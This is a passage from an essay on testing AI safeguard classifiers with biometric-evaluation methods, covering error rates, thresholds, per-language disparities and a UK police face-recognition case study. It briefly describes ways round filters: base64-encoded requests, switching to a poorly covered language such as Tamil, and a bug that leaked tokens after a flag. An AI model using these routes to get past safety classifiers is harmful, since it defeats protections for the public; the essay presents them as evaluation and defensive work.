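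BELLS has only 330 benign prompts, too few to measure the low false positive rates that matter. It lists LLM Guard, a filter from ProtectAI, at "0.0% ± 0.0%", but by the rule of 3 the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. GPT-4's rate of 1.5% comes from five wrongly flagged prompts. A tolerable estimate needs 30 errors. Only filters that flag more than 9% of benign prompts make that many, and their rates are too high for public use.

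The paper's main table also seems to contain a mistake. It shows LLM Guard catching 80% of direct harmful requests and almost no jailbreaks, but the breakdown by type of harm shows it catching almost no direct requests. The two column headings are probably swapped. The score weights both columns equally, so a swap would not affect the ranking, but a reader who relied on that table alone would get LLM Guard's strengths backwards.

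Most of these problems do not affect the main finding. GPT-4 caught more harmful prompts of both kinds than NVIDIA's NeMo, Lakera Guard and LangKit, and flagged fewer harmless ones, so none of the three could score higher than GPT-4 on these prompts, whatever weights are used. LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-4, but they caught under 5% of direct harmful requests. However, GPT-4 also did the first round of labelling, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped it a little.

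### Filters without a score

A model that outputs only 1 or 0 has no threshold to move, so a tester cannot draw its curve. Some commercial filters also return only a verdict. A tester can still plot the two error rates from those verdicts as a single point. Martin and colleagues plotted such points in their speech tests, which required every system to give both a score and a yes-or-no decision. They marked the results of the yes-or-no decisions on the curve with an asterisk.

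If the filter has several settings, such as low, medium and high, each one gives another point on the curve. Mansfield and Wayman advise testers to run separate live trials at each setting, because a system that accepts a person at a strict setting may reject the same person at a lenient one. If the filter is a language model, the tester could ask it for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict, though this changes the instructions and may change the model's judgement.

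Single points are enough to compare two filters when one has both rates lower, as with GPT-4 and NeMo. Otherwise someone has to decide how many false flags to accept for one extra catch. In one speech test, Martin and colleagues gave a miss ten times the weight of a false alarm and marked the point on each curve where the weighted total was lowest. The distance between that point and the asterisk showed how well the developers had chosen their threshold. A regulator could publish such a weighting for weapons or cyberattack filters so that developers know what to aim for.

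### Chains with several thresholds

Anthropic's two-stage system has one threshold for passing an exchange to the second classifier and another for refusing it. It might seem to need a surface instead of a curve. Biometric testers have long dealt with something similar. Large databases often sort their entries into bins and compare a new sample only with those in its own bin, which saves time, but if a sample lands in the wrong bin the matcher never sees its true partner. Mansfield and Wayman give formulas that combine the two steps. In a simple chain of two filters, they become

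$$\text{false negative rate} = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = e \times f$$

Here $m_1$ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first filter fails to pass on, and $m_2$ is the share of the harmful exchanges reaching the second filter that it misses. Among harmless exchanges, $e$ is the share that the first filter passes on, and $f$ is the share of those that the second filter flags. If the first filter misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the chain misses 6.9%.

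The total cannot fall below $m_1$ wherever the second threshold is set, so a developer should publish $m_1$. Cunningham and colleagues write only that the first classifier in one of their two-stage systems caught "the vast majority" of examples from earlier attacks.

A regulator can use one curve for the whole chain instead of a separate curve for every part. To draw it, the tester can try many combinations of thresholds, plot the pair of error rates for each, and keep the points along the lower left edge. Sharma and colleagues tried a range of threshold combinations for their input and output classifiers. They chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, but published only the result for that combination.

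Testing the whole chain also finds faults in how its parts work together. During Anthropic's contest, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, because the classifier had flagged the answer correctly.

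### Whether a curve would help attackers

Attackers can learn from a published curve how weak a filter is, for example that one attempt in 20 gets through, and developers may object to publishing it for that reason. But attackers could learn about as much by making a hundred attempts, and the curve contains no prompts. It doesn't reveal the threshold either, because its axes show error rates and not the filter's private scores. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their system for security, but still published how often it refused ordinary traffic and how often it blocked attacks.

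A breakdown by type of attack is riskier to publish than the overall curve. The BELLS paper reported that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but failed on requests in base64, a simple way of encoding text. An attacker who read this would know to try base64 first. For a filter that blocks requests about weapons, the tester could publish the overall curve and give the breakdown only to the developer and the regulator.

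This compromise fails when the test covers only one technique, like the one behind the June export controls, because the overall curve is then the same as the breakdown by technique. In that case, the tester could give the regulator the figures immediately and publish them once the developer has had time to retrain the classifier.

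## Error rates for each group of users

A filter's overall error rates are averages over all its users, so a low overall rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of harmless prompts in English and 1.6% of harmless prompts in Tamil. If one prompt in 50 is in Tamil and the rest are in English, the overall rate is only 0.13%, even though a harmless prompt in Tamil is 16 times as likely to be flagged as one in English.

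In biometric testing, a demographic differential is a difference in error rates between population groups at the same threshold. The best-known measurements come from NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects in face recognition.

### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. All four collections included sex and age, but only the mugshot collection included race. For the other three, the researchers used country of birth instead, and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a better indicator of ancestry. In one experiment, each verification algorithm made 195 billion comparisons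 between application portraits of different people.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application portraits, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times higher for women than for men, and were also higher for children and the elderly. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates.

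False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and the pattern depended on the quality of the photographs. On the well-lit mugshots, the algorithms missed the fewest matches for Black people. On the lower-quality border photographs, they generally missed more for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A tester who counted only misses on the mugshots would have reported that the algorithms worked best on Black faces, even though those faces also had elevated false positive rates.

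Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the usual pattern, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. NIST did not investigate why, but the likely explanation is that developers train on the faces they can easily get.

Some identification algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable difference in false positive rates between groups. NIST noted in its plain-language summary of the study that the most equitable identification algorithms were also among the most accurate. Grother and colleagues refused to average results across algorithms, comparing such an average to one of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A customer normally uses one algorithm, so only that algorithm's results matter to them.

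Error rates still differ between groups, and UK police have since had to deal with one such difference in their national photograph database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, gives figures for an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics. At a single threshold, the algorithm mistook one Polish man aged 20 to 35 for another in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, and one Nigerian woman over 65 for another in about 1 in 72.

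### Gender Shades tested a different task

Many people first heard about bias in face software through Gender Shades, a 2018 MIT study of programs that guess a person's gender from one photograph. According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the study's most-cited figure is that two of these programs got the gender of Black women wrong nearly 35% of the time. The association is a trade group whose members have an interest in defending face recognition, but it is right that the figure does not measure recognition, because a recognition algorithm compares two photographs and does not need to classify the gender of the person in either.

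Grother and colleagues made the same complaint, but they also called the MIT work a cautionary tale because it showed that group membership can strongly affect face-processing software and that such software differs a lot between developers. They asked anyone who reports bias to state which class of algorithm they tested.

People could easily make a similar mistake about chatbots by blaming a classifier for uneven refusals that come from the main model's training. Most of the published evidence on differences between languages concerns main models.

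### One threshold for every group

A face recognition system normally compares every score with one fixed threshold, because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues therefore argue that a tester should report both error rates for every group at that threshold. They complain that most academic studies instead set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false positive rate, and then compare the groups' false negative rates.

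The invented filter from above shows what goes wrong:

| | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| **Same threshold for both languages** | | |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 10% | 6% |
| **Separate thresholds, chosen to equalize false flags** | | |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 10% | 25% |

As deployed, with one threshold, the filter is too strict in Tamil. It misses fewer harmful prompts in Tamil than in English, but it flags harmless ones far more often. Someone who saw only the last two rows would think it was too lenient, because the second method makes the false-flag rates equal and so hides that gap. The 25% miss rate doesn't apply to the filter as deployed.

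One advantage safeguard classifiers have over face matchers is that software can usually tell what language a prompt is in, so a developer could set a separate threshold for each language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) tested this approach with simple classifiers that sort news articles and tweets in African languages. The system labels a text when it is confident and otherwise passes it to a person. With one threshold for all languages, it met its 90% reliability target on average, but the labels it gave Somali articles on its own were right only 79.5% of the time. With a threshold for Somali alone, they were right 94.4% of the time, but the system passed 43% of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5%.

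They needed only 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, but their target allowed errors on up to 10% of texts. Under the rule of 30, testing for a false positive rate of 0.1% takes about 30,000 harmless prompts in each language. A tester who examines a filter with several thresholds should use the thresholds its users get and report them.

The choice of harmless test items also affects the result. A face matcher can easily tell a young man from an old woman, so random pairs of strangers make it look better than it is. *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2011) tested a combination of three leading algorithms on moderately difficult photographs. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the combination found 79% of true matches when the strangers were paired at random, but 69% when both strangers were of the same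 sex and race. NIST now measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

Testing a safeguard classifier on casual conversation is like testing a biometric system on random pairs of people, because a weapons classifier can easily distinguish a request for a recipe from one about a nerve agent. For example, Anthropic's probe matched other classifiers on WildChat but not on harmless scientific requests. To learn how a filter treats biologists, a tester has to use harmless questions about biology.

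### Putting the differences into one number

A table of error rates becomes hard to read when there are many groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the web page with its current results, divides people into 50 groups by region, age and sex. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall, then summarizes how much the false match rate varies between groups. For false negatives, it uses a stricter threshold, set to produce one false match in 100,000 such comparisons, and compares the rates by region of birth.

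Suppose that the invented filter also flags 0.4% of harmless prompts in Turkish, so that its three rates are 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.6%. The simplest measure divides the worst rate by the best, which gives 16. Another divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, the cube root of the three rates multiplied together:

$$\frac{1.6}{\sqrt[3]{0.1 \times 0.4 \times 1.6}} = \frac{1.6}{0.4} = 4$$

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, takes every pair of groups into account. In the version that Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, adapted to biometrics, it is

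$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \times \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

where $n$ is the number of groups, the $x$ values are their error rates and $\bar{x}$ is the ordinary average. The first factor corrects for having few groups. G is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. For the three languages it is 1.5 × 6.0 / 12.6, or about 0.71.

The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's is the easiest to explain, but it depends on only two groups and is undefined if the best group has no errors. The ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean uses all the groups but is undefined in the same case, because one zero makes the geometric mean zero. The Gini coefficient is still defined in that case, but few people know intuitively what a value of 0.71 means.

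NIST compared such measures in a 2022 report, NIST IR 8429. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, an article on the draft, says that NIST favoured the ratio to the geometric mean. Nearly all the algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false negatives, but scores for false positives ran from just over 6 to more than 300.

None of the three measures reflects how high the rates are. A filter that flags 0.001% of harmless prompts in one language and 0.01% in another has a ratio of 10. One that flags 1% and 2% has a ratio of 2, yet speakers of both languages would prefer the first filter. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) gives the extreme case of a face matcher that declares every pair a match, which treats all groups identically but is useless. A report therefore has to give the rate for each group next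 to any summary measure.

A tester also should not add the two kinds of error together. Howard and colleagues applied an earlier measure that adds them to published results for 126 algorithms. Because false match rates are so much smaller than miss rates, differences in false match rates barely affected the total unless the tester gave them more than 99% of the weight. Safeguards have the same mismatch, with false positive rates near 0.1% and miss rates of several percent.

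The choice of groups can change a summary as much as the algorithm does. If a tester put equal numbers of English and Tamil prompts into one group, that group would have a rate of 0.85% against 0.4% for Turkish. The ratio would drop from 16 to about 2, and the Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.36. In 2022 the vendor Corsight AI announced equal false match rates for men and women across its Black and white test groups. In NIST's results, which covered more groups, its worst false match rate was still about 20 times the geometric mean, according to Biometric Update. Both statements can be true. (US regulators later acted against another vendor, IntelliVision, over claims that its software was free of bias.)

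Part 10 of the international biometric testing standard 19795 (ISO/IEC, 2024) now covers most of these choices. It has sections on choosing groups, selecting a threshold, calculating uncertainty and reporting how the system's owner manages the threshold. According to NIST, it requires the Gini coefficient and the ratio to the geometric mean. It discusses variables including language, sex, age and ethnicity.

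### Which languages filters handle badly

Language is the most obvious way for a safeguard tester to group users, because a classifier learns mainly from the languages that are common in its training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available filter, explains that if most of the training text in non-Latin scripts is harmful, a filter can learn to treat the script itself as a sign of danger and give higher scores to harmless questions in Hindi or Arabic. HaloGuard's developers designed part of their training data to prevent this. They also check each version on about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages, because a filter can do well in English and much worse in other languages.

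There is mixed evidence for the opposite error, missing more harm in languages other than English, which most researchers expect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, with protection against jailbreaks the weakest. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 configurations of commercial models, 10 languages and 1.9 million responses. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. A tester therefore can't assume that English is the safest language or that different models have the same weaknesses. Both papers judged models' answers, so neither measures the classifier separately.

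Some extreme results in the second paper came from severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed. If a translator garbles a harmful request, the filter may be right to pass it, but the test still counts that as a miss.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation by having language models write test items for each safety rule in the language of its source document. The rules come from 17 regulatory documents and cover 13 language settings. The items should read more naturally than translations, but each language has its own rules, so if a filter does worse in Turkish than in German, the reason may be that the Turkish rules are harder to apply. The labels are also too unreliable to measure low error rates, since people agreed with them only 81.6% of the time. All 13 settings use widely spoken languages, for which filters probably have the most training data.

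A tester comparing languages would do better to start from the narrow common list of forbidden help and have native speakers write versions of the same requests. The requests would then differ in language but not in content. This costs more than machine translation, but the tester could begin with a few hundred requests.

### Dialect, learners, age and profession

Tests of filters seem to have paid much less attention to variation within a language. *BabelSafe* does separate Canadian French from French. Vangala and Navya had separate data for Moroccan and Algerian Arabic, and their results suggest that even a threshold set for one variety can be less reliable on new data from that variety. When they set the threshold on one official batch of Moroccan tweets and tried it on another, the method met its reliability condition for only 80% of tweets instead of the intended 90%.

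A tester can measure the effect of dialect by having people write the same harmless request in standard English, in a dialect, and as an English learner would write it. The meaning stays the same, so a consistent difference in how often the filter flags the versions must come from the wording. Some of the people who label the prompts should also speak the dialect, because labelers who don't may misread the prompts in the same way the filter does.

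Differences in refusal rates by age are harder to interpret. A filter may misread teenagers' slang, but a developer may also intend to refuse a 14-year-old something that it would allow an adult. To separate errors from policy, the tester would need to make requests that the policy allows at both ages.

Profession probably matters most for the classifiers that guard against weapons and cyberattacks, because biologists and security testers ask about dangerous things all day. Someone who sends 50 harmless requests each working day would be wrongly flagged about once a month at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and two or three times a day at 5%. At the higher rate, most people would switch to another product. These professionals are so few that even a 5% rate among them would hardly change the overall false positive rate.

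Results by subject show how uneven filters can be, at least in what they miss. Kang and colleagues tested 19 filters on violations in several fields. Three of the better ones did very well on cybersecurity but poorly on code generation, which covers insecure or biased programs:

| Filter | Cybersecurity violations caught | Code generation violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B), from IBM | 90% | 55% |
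| WildGuard | 86% | 50% |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 90% | 33% |

A request's field only roughly indicates the user's profession, and counting the harmful requests a filter misses doesn't measure how often it blocks legitimate work. Anthropic has acknowledged blocking some legitimate coding and biology work, but a regulator would need to know the rates. A tester could measure them by asking working biologists and security researchers to contribute requests from their jobs, removing anything on the forbidden list, and reporting the share flagged for each profession.

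### Attackers can choose their group

A face recognition system that misses more people from one region lets those people pass, but a filter that misses more harmful requests in one language can be exploited by anyone who translates their prompts. For example, if a hypothetical filter misses 5% of harmful prompts in English and 40% in Tamil, and 2% of harmful prompts are in Tamil, its overall miss rate is 5.7%. Once attackers learn about the gap, they will all write in Tamil, and the miss rate will rise to 40%. If the main model gives useful help in Tamil, they can then translate its answers back.

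A filter's miss rate in its worst language is a better guide to its security than its average miss rate, however few people speak that language. The ratio of miss rates between languages hardly matters, because a filter that misses 40% of harmful prompts in every language would be weak despite having a perfect ratio of 1.

False flags, by contrast, harm only the people who get them. A Tamil speaker whose harmless question is flagged might try again in English, but not everyone can, and nobody should have to. The regulator is concerned here with fairness and lost service, so it needs to know how much the false flag rate differs between groups. It also needs to know the size of each group, which affects how many people lose out.

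Attackers can claim a profession as easily as they can change languages. If a developer finds that its classifier blocks too many biologists, it can't relax the classifier for everyone who claims to be a biologist. It has to verify those users, as Anthropic does for organisations that apply for Mythos, or make the classifier better at telling harmless biology from prohibited biology.

### Missing labels, small groups and disputed categories

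Error rates for each group are hard to measure in practice because prompts arrive without demographic labels. NIST could use existing government records, although these were imperfect. Howard and colleagues point out that police officers assigned the race labels on the mugshots. A chatbot company usually doesn't know its users' native language or profession, and users may not want it to.

A tester doesn't need the company's data to label a test set by group, because the tester recruits the writers and can ask them which group they belong to. Only monitoring of real traffic needs group labels for real users. For that, CDT (2024), a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, lists ways to measure fairness while protecting people's data. They include replacing names with codes, deleting data early, and publishing only totals, with random noise added if necessary, though the noise makes figures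 for small groups less precise. Software could also guess a writer's dialect, but it may guess worse for some dialects than for others. Grother and colleagues had the same worry about using an algorithm to estimate skin tone.

Small groups are a more serious problem, because rare errors need large samples. Suppose a tester has 3,000 harmless prompts in each of 20 languages, and the filter's true false positive rate is 0.1% in all of them. It should flag about three prompts per language. By chance alone, the language with the most flags will probably have at least six, and there is about a 64% chance that at least one language will have none. The tester would then report a large or even infinite ratio between the highest and lowest error rates, although the true rates are equal.

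Large gaps show up in small samples. With 3,000 prompts in each language, a filter with true flag rates of 0.1% for English and 1.6% for Tamil would flag about three English prompts and 48 Tamil ones, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. In face recognition, NIST found error rates that differed between groups by factors of 10 and 100. If filters have gaps close to that size, a modest test will reveal them, and the tester can spend the rest of the budget on the languages that look worst. The tester should confirm those results on new prompts, since chance partly determined which languages looked worst in the first round, and report a confidence interval for every group.

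People will also dispute how the groups are defined. NIST uses country of birth in place of ethnicity because it has no finer data, and it puts everyone born between Afghanistan and Myanmar into one South Asian group. NIST explains in its slides that a single group for all of Asia would be too coarse, which is surely right, but any boundary is partly arbitrary. Languages are easier to define than ethnic groups, though whether Moroccan Arabic counts as a language or a dialect is a matter of convention.

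Testers can produce useful results without settling such questions. Howard and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a Gini coefficient also state the grouping and the size of each group. A tester could also decide on the groups before seeing any scores and publish the error rates for each language, so that anyone who prefers a different grouping can recalculate.

### Whether equal rates cost accuracy

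The remaining objection is that a developer forced to equalize error rates may do it by making the system worse for everybody. Howard and colleagues found a trade-off between overall accuracy and even error rates among the best face recognition algorithms. One from DiDi missed about 0.22% of true matches. One from Intellifusion missed 0.38% but spread its errors more evenly, scoring 0.37 against DiDi's 0.54 on a Gini-based measure where lower is more even. A buyer would have to decide whether the more even spread is worth about 16 extra misses in every 10,000 true matches.

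But only nine of the 126 algorithms involved a choice between accuracy and evenness. For each of the other 117, some rival was at least as good on both and better on at least one, so a buyer could gain by switching. Publishing the error rates for each group reveals this without obliging anyone to equalize them. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a difference in error rates between groups is tolerable in any biometric application.

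For safeguards, the way a developer reduces false flags in one language affects how many harmful prompts the filter misses. NIST advises owners of face recognition systems to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives. If a filter's developer followed this advice, they would raise the threshold until Tamil speakers had few false flags, and the filter would miss more harmful prompts in every language. A separate threshold for Tamil would at first limit the extra misses to that language, but in the example above it would raise the Tamil miss rate from 6% to 25%, and attackers would switch to Tamil. To reduce false flags in Tamil without missing more harmful prompts, the developer has to make the classifier more accurate in Tamil, most likely by training it on more harmless Tamil text.

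## Testing the version and threshold in use

An error rate applies to one version of a system at one threshold. If the owner changes either, the published rate no longer describes what people are using, and outsiders may have no way to notice. UK police changed the threshold of their national face search twice in late 2024, and the public learned of the changes more than a year later.

### Three kinds of evaluation

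Biometric testers separate three kinds of evaluation, which Mansfield and Wayman set out in their guide to good practice. A technology evaluation runs every algorithm on the same stored samples, such as photographs, so the tester can repeat the test exactly and compare products fairly. NIST's face recognition tests are technology evaluations. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including the camera, in a staged version of the place where people will use it, such as a mock airport gate with volunteers walking through. An operational evaluation, the most realistic kind, measures a system in real use. Nobody can repeat it exactly, and the tester often can't find out the right answers because, for example, no record shows that an airport gate let an impostor through.

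The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that 81 of 4,006 searches of two national image databases, or 2.02%, produced a positive match. This is a typical operational figure. It measures how often a search helped the police, but it reveals little about accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the people in the other 3,925 searches were in either database.

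Safeguards can be tested in all three ways. Running a filter on hidden prompts is a technology evaluation. Anthropic's contest was close to a scenario evaluation, since people attacked a complete system that the company had set up for them. Cunningham and colleagues did part of an operational evaluation when they ran their classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic. They could count the flags, but not the harmful exchanges that the system missed.

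### Prototypes and products

NIST accepts prototypes, so a developer can enter an algorithm that nobody can buy. This lets NIST follow the state of the art, but vendors and users can reasonably object when people treat the results as measurements of products on sale.

Vendors can object that NIST tests only part of what they sell. A product may also include a camera, software that rejects blurred pictures and a limit on retries, all of which affect its error rate. A company that sells face recognition as an online service would also have to take the service apart to fit NIST's interface.

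A user has the opposite worry, that the tested algorithm is better than the one in the product. A vendor's best research algorithm may be too slow or need too much memory for the product, or the customer may be running a version from several years ago. NIST gives each submission its own label, so a buyer can ask which one the product contains, but has to trust the vendor's answer. In 2019, Grother and colleagues advised system owners to know their algorithm and to measure its accuracy on their own images.

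### How the police database was tested

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, followed that advice for the Police National Database, which forces across the UK use to share intelligence. The database holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. Officers can search these for faces similar to one in a picture from a security camera or phone. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police run around 25,000 such searches a month, using software from Cognitec.

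In *Facial Recognition Technologies*, the National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested the same version of Cognitec's software that police were using. It ran a technology evaluation under the ISO standards with 3,914 photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras from agencies, along with some police cadets under 18. The pictures included custody-style portraits, selfies and snapshots from ordinary cameras and a police smartphone. The laboratory placed images of the 401 people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

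It then ran two sets of searches. In 3,513 of them, the person was in the database, and with no threshold the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three. In the other 3,914, the laboratory had removed the person's own photograph, so anyone whom the software returned was a false match. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
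|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The false match columns give the share of searches that returned at least one wrong person, grouped by who was in the search picture. A false match harms the person wrongly returned from the database, who could become a suspect, and not the person in the picture. The two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex.

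The difference between groups at 0.80 is far too large to be due to chance, but the test could not measure its size precisely. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as the rate, so it probably comes from false matches in one or two searches. Newspapers reported that the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, and that ratio is imprecise for the same reason.

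### From the test to the live database

The laboratory tested the right version, but mostly with sharp, well-framed photographs, whereas police often search with a still from a security camera. Poor pictures change the scores and therefore the error rates, and the laboratory warned that owners might need to adjust the threshold for such pictures.

The live database also holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test database. In the test, the software returned a false match in 0.2% of searches at a threshold of 0.85. If every comparison were independent, a database of 19 million would raise that rate to nearly 20%. The real increase is probably smaller, since false matches tend to cluster on certain faces, but a threshold that looks safe in the test may still produce too many false matches in use.

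The mix of people in the database can also affect the gap. The test database had about 30,000 pictures each of Black women and white men. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, Black women are 1% and white men 69%. If the live database has the same mix, it contains about six times as many Black women as the test database and over 400 times as many white men. It would then add far more lookalikes for a white man's picture than for a Black woman's. The gap in live use could therefore be quite different from the one in the table, and only a test on the live database could measure it.

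The laboratory did this kind of calculation for the pictures police search with. At a threshold of 0.70, and with equal numbers of search pictures from each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the laboratory reweighted the pictures to match arrests, Black women's share fell to 9%.

### A threshold raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

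That drop does not show how many criminals the police failed to identify, because the lost results included both true matches and strangers. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the true matches, so if the same was true of police pictures, most of the lost results were false. But if blurred pictures get much lower scores, the police may have lost many good leads. They could have found out by keeping the lower threshold for a month and recording which of the results between the two thresholds turned out to be right.

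The council's lead for the database said, in a statement carried by DESIblitz, that police had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public. That may be true, but the Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, and without it outsiders will find it hard to judge a choice between missing criminals and wrongly suspecting people.

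The laboratory's table allows a rough guess at the operational threshold. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software found the true match in over 99% of searches. In the table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reach that rate, and those thresholds show large differences between groups. The Home Office described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances". Readers of that summary alone would not know that those circumstances probably included the setting in everyday use.

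### Twenty-one months to publication

*Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones, gives the dates. The laboratory shared draft findings with the department in March 2024, and ministers first heard of the bias that October. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October 2025. The Home Office published it on December 4.

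The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee most forces in England and Wales, complained through their association, the APCC (2025), that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

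The laboratory was independent of Cognitec and seems to have done the work well. But the Home Office was responsible for the system, commissioned the test and controlled when the results came out. NIST avoids this conflict of interest because it doesn't run the systems it tests. A government that tests a safeguard on a model its own departments depend on would have the same conflict as the Home Office.

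### The defence that people check every match

The Home Office's main defence is that no decision rests on the software alone. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must look for other evidence before acting. After the test, police reissued the training and guidance for database users. According to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned by mistake.

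This defence could be correct, but the laboratory's results don't support it, because the evaluation explicitly excluded the operators' checks. The software's false matches are also hard for a reviewer to catch, because it picks out the most similar strangers among millions of people.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which searches with existing pictures, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the results so heavily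 that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The human check works some of the time, but nobody has measured how often. The inspectors examined cases and practices. This is the only way to learn whether officers follow the rules, but it doesn't produce an error rate. To measure one, a tester would need to run a scenario evaluation in which trained officers review candidate lists with known answers.

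The number of false leads may also be growing. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells such software, cites the inspectors as reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If that is right, the share is higher than the 56% from before the threshold rose, though the two figures may not cover the same systems.

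### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". A later Home Office page identifies it as Idemia's MBSS, intended for a new national face matching service.

The old algorithm also had such a setting. At 0.90 it produced no false matches for anyone, and at 0.85 the laboratory found no significant differences in false matches. Police stopped using a high threshold because it returned too few leads. The new algorithm's value therefore depends on how many true matches it finds on police pictures at the threshold that forces will keep using.

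Whether a test finds "no significant variation" also depends on its size. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women still had a false match rate of 1.2%, compared with zero for white people. The test included only 401 people, so a difference of that size could have been due to chance. The same difference might have been significant in a larger test.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) has since called on all police forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from how people are chosen for a watchlist. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectors reported, proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

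### How far safeguards resemble the police case

The police forces that complained about the higher threshold were losing leads, while the extra false matches at the lower one affected people who had no say in the choice. Developers of safeguards face a similar imbalance, because their customers notice false flags and complain about them, but the public bears most of the harm from the exchanges that a filter misses. In both cases the pressure favours the people who can complain, although it pushes the threshold in opposite directions, since police wanted more matches and a chatbot's customers want fewer flags.

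Anthropic announced that it had relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier. If a developer loosened a filter without announcing it, probably no one would notice for some time. Users whose questions were no longer blocked would have no reason to report the change, and attackers would want to keep it quiet.

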